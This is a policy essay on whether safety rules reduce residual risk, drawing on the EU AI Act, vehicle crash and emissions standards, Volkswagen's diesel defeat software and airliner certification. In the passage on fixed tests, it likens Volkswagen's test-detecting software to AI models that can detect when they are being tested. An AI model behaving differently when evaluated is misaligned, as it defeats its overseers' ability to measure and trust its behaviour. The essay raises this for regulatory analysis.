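# Does Mandated Compliance Reduce Residual Risk? Evidence from Product Safety, Cybersecurity and AI Regulation

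## Residual risk and how to tell whether a rule reduces it

Safety and security rules require firms to take measures against harm. Car makers must fit seat belts, hospitals must restrict access to patient records, and medical device makers must work out how their products could injure someone. Regulators mostly judge these rules by compliance, meaning whether a firm meets the stated requirements according to the evidence the rule asks for, such as a document, a test result or an inspector's visit. But a firm can meet every requirement and still cause nearly as much harm as before, and the harm a rule targets can decline even when firms fall short of it.

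Inherent risk is the expected harm from an activity before anyone applies a safety or security measure. Such a measure is called a control, for instance a seat belt, a software patch or a second login factor. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the controls in place, including any harm that the controls have moved elsewhere or created. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, so a firm with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing £100m has an expected loss of £1m a year, even though it loses nothing in most years.

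### Residual risk in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "residual risk" for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 9*, consolidated to July 2026, the provider of such a system must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The provider's measures must bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organisations that will use the system. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance.

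Nobody can yet measure the effect on harm because the duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 deferred them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready before firms had to comply, according to Danish Standards in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

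The wording follows older product-safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices, has an almost identical clause. Device makers commonly follow ISO 14971, published by the International Organization for Standardization as *Medical devices* (2019). It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after control measures. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. The British standards body BSI explains how to evaluate the total in *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*. The manufacturer considers all the remaining risks together, since several small ones may add up to a large one, and weighs them against the device's benefits. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls, changes the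 device, narrows its intended use or abandons it.

In both regimes the firm that sells the product makes the first judgement about what risk is acceptable, and lawyers have argued over how it should do so. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original approach unworkable and favoured amendments to introduce reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act to a test from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a firm keeps reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the gain. The enacted Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which leaves out much of the harm a control might push onto other firms or systems. ISO 14971 goes a little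 further by including a clause on risks that arise from the control measures.

Many laws do not use the concept of residual risk. In *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*, Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025) found no acknowledgement of residual or acceptable risk in the EU's data protection regulation, in the essential requirements of its Cyber Resilience Act for connected products, or in the certification scheme of its Cybersecurity Act. A firm can comply with such a rule without estimating how much risk remains.

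### Four ways a rule can work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage at which they intervene. A rule that prescribes a control, such as installing a certain type of valve or inspecting equipment every six months, intervenes at the acting stage. A rule that sets a test intervenes at the output stage. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* gives the examples of an electrical part that must survive a shock test and a building that must empty within a set time. A rule that requires a risk-management process intervenes at the planning stage and leaves the firm to find its own hazards and choose its own controls.

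Disclosure rules, which require firms to publish or report information, fit this scheme less neatly. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish rules meant simply to inform the public from those meant to make managers notice the harm their firm causes, and they count the second kind as an elementary form of process rule. Both kinds reduce harm only if customers, investors or managers act on what they learn, so they deserve separate treatment from rules that require a firm to address the hazard.

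Which type of rule is suitable depends largely on what the regulator knows. Prescribing a control makes sense if officials know which action prevents the harm and firms are similar. Setting a test makes sense if they can measure the result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer recommend process rules for the remaining cases, where firms differ widely and the harm is hard to observe. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI among those cases because its uses are varied and change fast, and they treat Article 9 as mainly a process rule. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness after governments imposed process rules in those fields, but add that good results are "never guaranteed".

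The US Department of Agriculture introduced such a rule for food safety in 1996, when it required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at every stage, identifies the points where it can remove or reduce the danger, sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and records what it did when a reading exceeded the limit. The regulator has to judge whether the plan is adequate, which is harder than checking that a valve is there. The Food and Drug Administration, which applied the same system to seafood, could inspect fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead.

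### A formula for residual risk

A short formula separates what a compliance record captures from what it misses:

residual risk = L(1 − s·a·q·e) + D

L is the inherent loss. The next four terms range from 0 to 1: s is the share of the loss that the control addresses, a is the adoption rate, q is the quality of implementation, and e is the control's effectiveness when firms implement it properly. D is the risk that the control creates or moves elsewhere.

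To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the firms in an industry together stand to lose £1m a year to computer break-ins, and a new rule requires a second login factor. Stolen passwords account for 60% of the loss (s = 0.6), and the second factor, properly set up, stops 80% of those attacks (e = 0.8). Nearly every firm adopts it (a = 0.95), but many exempt their administrators or leave an old remote connection open, so it works only half as well as it should (q = 0.5). With D at zero, the product of the four terms is 0.228, so the rule reduces the loss by 22.8%, to a residual risk of £772,000 a year, even though recorded compliance is 95%.

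| Case | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| As above | £772,000 |
| Every firm adopts (a = 1) | £760,000 |
| Firms implement the control fully (q = 1) | £544,000 |
| The 5% of firms that do not adopt carry 40% of the loss (a, weighted by loss, = 0.6) | £856,000 |
| Attackers turn to other victims and cause £228,000 of harm there (D = £228,000) | £1,000,000 |

In this example, an inspector who gets the last 5% of firms to adopt a second factor saves £12,000 a year, while getting existing adopters to use it properly saves £228,000. If 70% of firms already used a second factor, at the same quality, before the rule existed, residual risk was £832,000 at that point and the rule reduced it by only another £60,000.

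The multiplication is a simplification, because half-finished work does not always give half the protection. Locking the front door may give none if the back door is open. The four types of rule also affect different terms. Prescribing a control fixes s in advance and generates records of a. A test measures q and e together, but only under test conditions. Under a process rule, even s depends on how honestly the firm looked for hazards. D is the term regulators are least likely to see, because the harm may appear at a firm or in a sector they do not supervise. When many firms move to one provider, it may also appear as a failure they all share. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI regulation often displaces harm in this way while compliance rises. The argument is plausible, but Paz offers no data on the size of D.

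### Symbolic compliance

Low quality can come from a small budget, a lack of skill or symbolic compliance, in which an organisation formally adopts a required practice but leaves daily work largely unchanged. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the mechanism in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". They argued that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Because they can also interfere with the work, managers keep the two separate, a practice scholars call decoupling.

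Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found something similar in American employment. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left open what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and judges later came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often with little inquiry into how well they worked. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related change in *The Audit Society* (1997). As auditing spread beyond company accounts, auditors who could not examine the work itself examined the systems for controlling it, and organisations learned to produce what an auditor could check. Process rules seem especially vulnerable to this problem. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise" to avoid plans that would be effective but costly.

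Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, widened the idea by adding to the classic gap between policy and practice a gap between means and ends, in which the organisation does what its policy says but the practice does little for the goal. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss the two gaps as "policy–practice" and "means–ends" decoupling. In the formula, a gap between policy and practice is a low q, and a gap between means and ends is a low e or s. A firm that makes every employee change passwords monthly has a q close to 1, but it is no safer if the changes do not stop intruders. A good auditor will catch a firm that skips the practice, but finding out that the practice is useless requires a count of actual harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers on corporate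 responsibility to move from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what the programmes do for society and the environment.

Other scholars think formal adoption is worth more than this suggests. A firm that creates a compliance office purely for show has still hired people whose careers depend on the office mattering. They ask for a budget, collect figures and train colleagues. Employees and outsiders can also hold the firm to what it has put in writing. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) raised the possibility of such a "creeping commitment" in a study of the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects. Some gaps between policy and practice are also unintended. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressure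 decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the response could be deliberate or unplanned.

Evidence from American meat plants gives this view some support. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, mostly incomplete hazard analyses. Yet Coglianese and Lazer report that the department's own sampling found Salmonella down by roughly 10 to 60% from the levels before the rule, depending on the product, so plants with defective plans may still have become cleaner. A study that stops after one year cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because q should rise over the years after a rule takes effect if formal adoption builds real capacity, but stay flat or even fall as outside pressure eases if adoption is only ceremonial.

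### Measuring the effect of a rule

The Salmonella figures compare the same industry before and after a rule, and Coglianese and Lazer caution that such comparisons do not control for other causes. Two of their other cases illustrate the problem. Damage claims in the US chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal workplace rule on chemical process safety dates only from 1992, halfway through that period. Massachusetts credited its 1989 law on toxic-chemical planning with part of an 87% cut in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without a comparable law also had better-than-average declines. To isolate a rule's effect, a researcher needs to compare firms that faced it with similar firms that did not, over the same years.

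When serious accidents are rare, it takes many years of data to tell whether a rule reduces them. Suppose each firm in two groups of 1,000 has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a rule cuts that chance by a fifth in one group. The expected yearly counts are ten accidents and eight, a difference that chance alone often produces. Researchers would need about 35 years of data for a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. They therefore often measure more frequent events, such as contaminated samples or minor injuries, which is reasonable if those events rise and fall with serious accidents. Counting adopted controls is a poorer substitute because it measures only whether firms adopted the controls.

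Many harms also go unreported, and a rule can change the share that firms report. If true incidents fall from 100 to 80 while that share doubles from 30% to 60%, the official count rises from 30 to 48, and a successful rule appears to have failed. An ineffective rule can also appear to work if firms report less because honest records invite penalties. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm has little to gain from recording a hazard that an inspector would be unlikely to spot.

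Selection effects are differences between compliant firms and others that existed before any firm complied. Careful firms tend to seek certificates early, and they have fewer accidents with or without one. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms is therefore unreliable, because the certified firms may have been safer to begin with. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that regulators could make use of selection: where audits are voluntary, inspectors may assume that firms which decline one carry higher risk.

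A randomised trial addresses selection bias by randomly choosing which firms face a requirement or inspection. With enough firms, the two groups start out alike, so researchers can attribute a later difference in harm to the intervention, allowing for chance. Researchers have run such field experiments on workplace inspections and paid auditors. But legislators seldom apply laws at random, so most studies of whole rules use a different design.

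A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. For example, if injuries per 1,000 workers fall from 50 to 35 where a rule applies and from 48 to 40 where it does not, the estimated effect of the rule is 15 minus 8, or 7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers. A before-and-after comparison of the regulated group alone would give 15, because it does not subtract the improvement seen without the rule. The groups can start at different injury rates, but the method assumes that those rates would have moved in parallel without the rule. If they moved in parallel in earlier years, the assumption is more believable, though not proven.

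Comparing regulated and unregulated groups overstates a rule's benefit if the rule shifts harm from one to the other. If a rule prevents no injuries but shifts 3 from the regulated group to an unregulated group of the same size, the count falls by 3 in one group and rises by 3 in the other, so the estimated benefit is 6. A rule that covers every firm from the same day leaves no unregulated group for comparison. Researchers therefore depend on incidental differences in coverage, such as a size threshold that exempts small firms or a start date that differs from state to state.

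## Vehicle crash standards and diesel emissions tests

New American cars have had to meet federal safety standards and federal exhaust limits since 1968. The safety standards require some equipment, such as seat belts, and set crash tests for much of the rest. The exhaust rules set a laboratory test and let the manufacturer decide how to pass it. Recorded compliance was high for decades under both regimes, but for diesel cars the laboratory results were a poor predictor of emissions on the road.

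### How NHTSA estimates lives saved

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards and has evaluated their effects since 1975. It usually compares the risk of death in vehicles built just before and just after a model gained a safety feature, using a national census of fatal crashes. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, combined these evaluations to estimate that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012.

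The calculation starts from recorded deaths. If a device cuts the risk of death by a fraction e, then N deaths in vehicles with the device imply N/(1 − e) deaths without it. For example, in head-on collisions with other vehicles, energy-absorbing steering columns cut driver deaths by 12.1%, three-point seat belts cut the remainder by 42%, and air bags cut what is left by 25.3%. Of 1,000 drivers who would have died in cars with 1960 technology, 879 would still die with the new column, 510 with the column and a belt, and 381 with all three. Kahane works backwards from the 381 recorded deaths, removing the newest device first, and infers that the three devices saved 619 people. A different order would change each device's share of the lives saved, but not the total.

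The table gives his estimates for some of the main technologies. The figures for lives saved cover cars and light trucks, while the dates are for cars only.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Model year when half of new cars had it | Standard took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts, all types | 329,715 | 1962 (front lap belts), 1974 (front three-point belts) | 1968, 1973 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 1967 | 1968 |
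| Frontal air bags | 42,856 | 1992 | 1987–1990 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 1965 | 1968 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 1973 (door beams), 2006 (side air bags) | 1973, 2011–2015 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 2010 | 2009–2012 |

Deaths of vehicle occupants per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology, including greater use of seat belts, and a 57% reduction in the remaining risk to all other factors, such as better roads, better medicine and an older driving population.

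By 2014, NHTSA had evaluated 44 safety technologies and found a statistically significant reduction in deaths for 31 of them. Antilock brakes reduced crashes by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks, but had no significant effect on deaths. A federal standard requires locks that hold the folding front seats of two-door cars in place, but these showed no significant benefit of any kind despite ample data. Another 24 standards had not been evaluated, in some cases because it was impossible to tell from crash records which vehicles had changed.

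The total is hypothetical, as Kahane acknowledges. It assumes that people would have driven the same distances in the same way without the devices, but a much higher death toll might have led to lower speed limits or stricter licensing. NHTSA is also assessing its own programme, although outsiders can check the work more easily because it measures deaths.

### How much of the benefit came from the standards

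Kahane credits 547,938 of the lives saved to equipment that complied with a standard already in force and 65,563 to voluntary improvements. This split is based largely on dates. Most new cars had stronger door locks by 1965, but every life saved by such a lock in a car built after the 1968 standard is credited to the standard, even though manufacturers might have kept fitting the locks without it. The method also errs in the other direction, because it counts devices fitted early to prepare for a deadline as voluntary.

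In a later NHTSA report, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) try to separate the effects of mandates from those of voluntary improvements more carefully. They put the total cost of the safety technologies from 1968 to 2019 at just over $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the value of avoided losses in quality of life. They attribute 63% of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements and the rest to standards that manufacturers met voluntarily. NHTSA's publicity piece *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the same period, but that figure appears to include the voluntary improvements.

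Seat belts also needed a rule that made people wear them. The federal standard put belts in every new car from 1968, but many people left them unfastened. The largest jump in lives saved, from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, came when states began to fine people for not wearing belts. In the residual risk formula, adoption (a) was already high, and the state laws raised the quality of implementation (q).

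### Stability control and automatic braking

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to skid. Kahane reports that it cut crashes that begin with a rollover by 72% in cars and 64% in light trucks, and collisions with fixed objects by 45% in cars and 67% in light trucks. It saved an estimated 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles on the road had it, so the annual figure should have grown as older vehicles were scrapped. The effect of the mandate is less certain than that of the technology, since manufacturers had offered stability control since 1998 and half of new light trucks had it by 2008, a year before the standard began to phase in. The rule brought it to the remaining models, probably sooner than manufacturers would have added it voluntarily.

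Automatic emergency braking has spread even further without a mandate. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to make it standard, and by the end of 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French translation. In 2025, a partnership of NHTSA and car manufacturers reported that the systems reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, with newer models doing slightly better than older ones, but frontal crashes with pedestrians by only 9%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, had earlier found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overall, but no difference on unlit roads at night.

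NHTSA's 2024 standard is meant to improve these systems. It requires a vehicle to avoid hitting the one in front at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA expected this to save at least 360 lives a year. The industry's trade association sued to block the rule in January 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031 because its tests of 2025 models showed that current systems perform poorly at high speed and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). It also feared that manufacturers would be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. All the measured benefits so far therefore come from voluntary systems, and the strict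 performance test has not yet directly affected safety.

### Did safer cars lead to riskier driving?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers would respond to safer cars by taking more risks. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down, and some of the extra danger falls on pedestrians and cyclists. In the formula, this extra danger is part of D, the risk that a control creates or moves elsewhere.

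Peltzman estimated how US road deaths had varied with income, alcohol consumption, the share of young drivers and other factors before the federal standards, then projected the death rate forward to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the safety devices the standards required, but he found no reduction in total deaths compared with his projection. There were fewer vehicle occupant deaths than he predicted, but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His comparison of states did not show this pattern. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, described the evidence more cautiously as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

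In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) criticized Peltzman's reliance on trends in published death totals, pointing out that several researchers had found substantially fewer occupant deaths in crashes. Kahane's later figures suggest that the effect of safety technology would also have been easy to miss in national totals. He estimated that it prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because most cars on the road were still old. In the same years, the large post-war generation was learning to drive, which pushed deaths up.

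Other economists ran similar tests and disagreed about the size of the offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a substantial offset but could not estimate it precisely.

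State seat-belt laws offer a better test because their staggered start dates allow a difference-in-differences comparison. Cohen and Einav (2003) used this method on data from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. Occupant deaths fell by 5.9% under primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by 4% under secondary laws, which allow a fine only after a stop for something else. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose. But their estimate of the benefit of wearing a belt was significantly smaller than the figure NHTSA used.

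Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced those results and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, while the effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical model. Death rates had moved in parallel before the primary laws and dropped once they took effect. Most of their estimates again showed no change in deaths outside the vehicle. But when they weighted states by population, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more such deaths in three of four versions. Their main results rule out an offset close to the complete one Peltzman reported, but not a small one.

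Suppose a primary seat belt law raises belt use from 25% to 45% of occupants, and a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, which is Kahane's figure for cars. If nobody drove differently and the new belt wearers were typical occupants, occupant deaths would fall by about 10%, which is a rough upper limit on the law's effect. The measured fall is smaller, at 5 to 9%. Riskier driving could explain some of the shortfall, but so could the reluctance of the most dangerous drivers to buckle up even when the law requires it.

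The offset may be larger for other devices. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers in Washington State and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which they took as a sign that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips. NHTSA's evaluations, however, found that antilock brakes reduced crashes and injuries, though not deaths, and that air bags reduced both injuries and deaths. Deaths are too rare to measure well in a sample of individual drivers, so the census of fatal crashes is stronger evidence on whether air bags save lives. But comparing people's chances of surviving a crash cannot show whether air bags lead to more crashes.

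### How Volkswagen passed the diesel test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. The main US test for cars took place indoors on rollers. A driver followed a published sequence of speeds, which every manufacturer knew in advance, while instruments sampled the exhaust. The test lasted about half an hour, averaging 21 mph and never exceeding 57 mph. Europe's test was even gentler, with 20 minutes of slow acceleration and steady cruising.

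Controlling nitrogen oxides has drawbacks for the driver. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), one technology injects a urea solution into the exhaust, which requires a tank and a pump. The other stores the gases in a trap and periodically burns them off with extra diesel, which reduces fuel economy and performance. Volkswagen used both, on different models.

Volkswagen used software that distinguished the emissions test from ordinary driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the engine computer monitored the steering wheel's position, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The steering position helped identify a test because the car is tested on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched the official test, the computer ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it weakened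 them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, expecting the results to show Europe how clean diesels could be. The team put portable instruments in three cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and up hills. Its 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so compliance on the road was possible. Both Volkswagens had passed on rollers in a California state laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after state and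 federal officials had questioned it for more than a year. The EPA made the case public shortly afterwards.

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a wider problem. In 2014 the ICCT compiled road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars from several manufacturers and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. After the scandal, the British government tested 37 diesel models. It found no other make using Volkswagen's type of software, but cars built to the latest limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) emitted about 500 mg/km on average. Many manufacturers, for instance, had designed their emissions controls to weaken in cold weather, which they said protected the engine.

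The ICCT's series *From Laboratory to Road* shows a similar widening gap between test and road results for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide. In 2001, new European cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test. By the mid-2010s, they emitted about 40% more. Much of the increase came from legal ways of preparing the test car, such as choosing favourable tyres and removing optional equipment.

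### Why a fixed test invites this

The same thing had happened with American truck engines in the 1990s. Their test averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to favour responsiveness over clean exhaust. In 1998 the leading manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for the EPA.

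Coglianese and Nash compare the two scandals in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, which draws on their longer study *The Law of the Test* (2017). The main attraction of a performance standard is that firms can choose how to meet it, so they can look for the cheapest way to cut pollution. But the law can enforce only the result of a specified test, and the cheapest way to pass may do little to reduce pollution. A repeatable test is fair to competing firms and makes their results comparable. However, manufacturers also know exactly which conditions count, and an engine computer can adjust to them in an instant. The same problem arises with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

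The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* distinguishes evasion, such as Volkswagen's, from "teaching to the test", where a firm follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Prosecutors can punish evasion once someone finds it. The gap between laboratory and on-road carbon dioxide emissions came mostly from teaching to the test, so closing it required a better test.

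### What changed when Europe tested cars on the road

Europe repeatedly tightened its laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides before it tested cars on the road. In 2017, Germany's environment agency estimated how much diesel cars built to each limit emitted in everyday driving.

| European standard | Laboratory limit (mg/km) | Estimated road emissions (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 4, from 2005 | 250 | 674 |
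| Euro 5, from 2009 | 180 | 906 |
| Euro 6, from 2014, before road tests | 80 | 507 |

From Euro 4 to Euro 6, the diesel emissions limit fell by 68%, but emissions on the road fell by only 25%. Emissions rose under Euro 5, even though its limit was stricter than Euro 4's.

The European Union has required a road emissions test for new car models since September 2017 and for all new cars since September 2019. The car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, split between town, country and motorway. The route, traffic and weather vary, so software cannot recognise the test simply by matching a known sequence of speeds. Regulators at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 mg/km, to give manufacturers time to adapt and to cover measurement error. They later reduced the multiple to 1.43.

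The German motoring club ADAC reported in 2019 that the first diesel cars to meet the road requirement emitted on average 76% less nitrogen oxide in its tests than earlier Euro 6 models, and 85% less than Euro 5 models. A 76% reduction from the German agency's figure of 507 mg/km would leave about 120 mg/km, which is above the laboratory limit but within the road allowance. This is only a rough guide because the samples differ.

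The scandal, threatened city bans on older diesels and cheaper technology may all have contributed to the fall, but two comparisons suggest that road testing caused much of it. The first is with lorries, for which Europe had required on-road checks several years before it did for cars. In 2017 the ICCT reported that new diesel lorries emitted about 210 mg/km of nitrogen oxides, less than half as much as new diesel cars, despite their much larger engines. The second is with carbon dioxide, for which Europe introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 but no limit on the road. The ICCT found that the gap between official and everyday carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022.

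Road tests exclude very cold weather, high altitude and hard acceleration, and researchers at the European Commission found higher emissions from some cars when they drove them outside the permitted conditions. No one has counted the deaths that the change prevented, because a death from air pollution cannot be traced to a particular car. Researchers have to estimate the toll with models. One team estimated that diesel vehicles exceeding their certified limits caused about 38,000 early deaths in 2015 across 11 large markets.

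### Why the results differed

Crash tests are also fixed and public, and manufacturers design for them. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating cars on a crash that strikes only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened that side. When the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one would have earned the same rating. Even so, the reinforced side protects drivers in real crashes. The reinforcement remains in place on the road, whereas software can turn off an emissions control as soon as the test ends.

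Owners also have a stronger personal interest in crash protection than in emissions controls. A buyer benefits from a car that protects its occupants and may pay more for one. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people, while the owner has to use more fuel or fluid or accept lower performance. Few Volkswagen owners had any reason or any way to find out that their cars' emissions controls were weak.

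Who did the testing matters less here than what regulators could learn about results on the road. American manufacturers certify their own cars against the crash standards and did most of their own emissions testing too, much as aircraft makers do approval work under delegated authority. Since 1975 NHTSA has had a record of every fatal crash, with the make and age of the vehicles, so it could discover that antilock brakes were not reducing deaths. Emissions regulators had few comparable measurements of individual cars in everyday use, and they saw no sign of a problem in years of laboratory certificates.

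## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design, its production and each finished aircraft. The manufacturer's staff do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Fatal accidents have become far rarer under this system, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, whose design the FAA had approved, crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

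### The fall in fatal accidents

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. More recently the improvement has slowed. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, there were 1.27 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2021–25, compared with 1.31 in 2016–25. In 2025 there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, up from 244 in 2024 and 72 in 2023. A single crash can double a year's deaths, so longer averages are a better guide. IATA's head put the rate for 2021–25 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights (Connecting Travel, 2026).

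Researchers credit regulation, accident investigation, incident reporting, training and better technology for safer air travel, but their effects are hard to separate because they work together. For example, engineers had already built a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, but the FAA required it only after an airliner flew into a Virginia mountainside in 1974. Such crashes then became much rarer among US airlines. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of the FAA and the industry, reported an 83% fall in the risk of death on US airlines in the decade to 2008. It had chosen its safety measures using accident and incident data, and airlines adopted many of them voluntarily. However, the 83% figure is the team's own before-and-after comparison, which doesn't isolate the effect of its programme.

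The contribution of design certification to airline safety is especially uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* (2024) notes that design flaws and manufacturing defects have seldom been a significant factor in airline crashes. This may be because certification catches most of them, or because they were never the main hazard. Every airliner must be certified, so there is no uncertified group for comparison. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, about six times the world average, although its airlines mostly fly types certified under similar rules. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from how airlines operate and maintain their aircraft, and from the airports and air traffic control they depend on.

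### Why manufacturers approve much of their own work

The FAA issues three main certificates. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules, a production certificate confirms that the factory can build to that design repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. A type certificate requires thousands of findings that a particular part, test or analysis satisfies a particular rule. The manufacturer groups these findings into certification plans, and the FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to delegate. By November 2016, four months before it approved the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

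The people who make delegated findings are Boeing employees but legally represent the FAA. Before 2009, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt with it directly. Under the system that replaced this, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorised a unit within Boeing, and Boeing managers chose and supervised its members.

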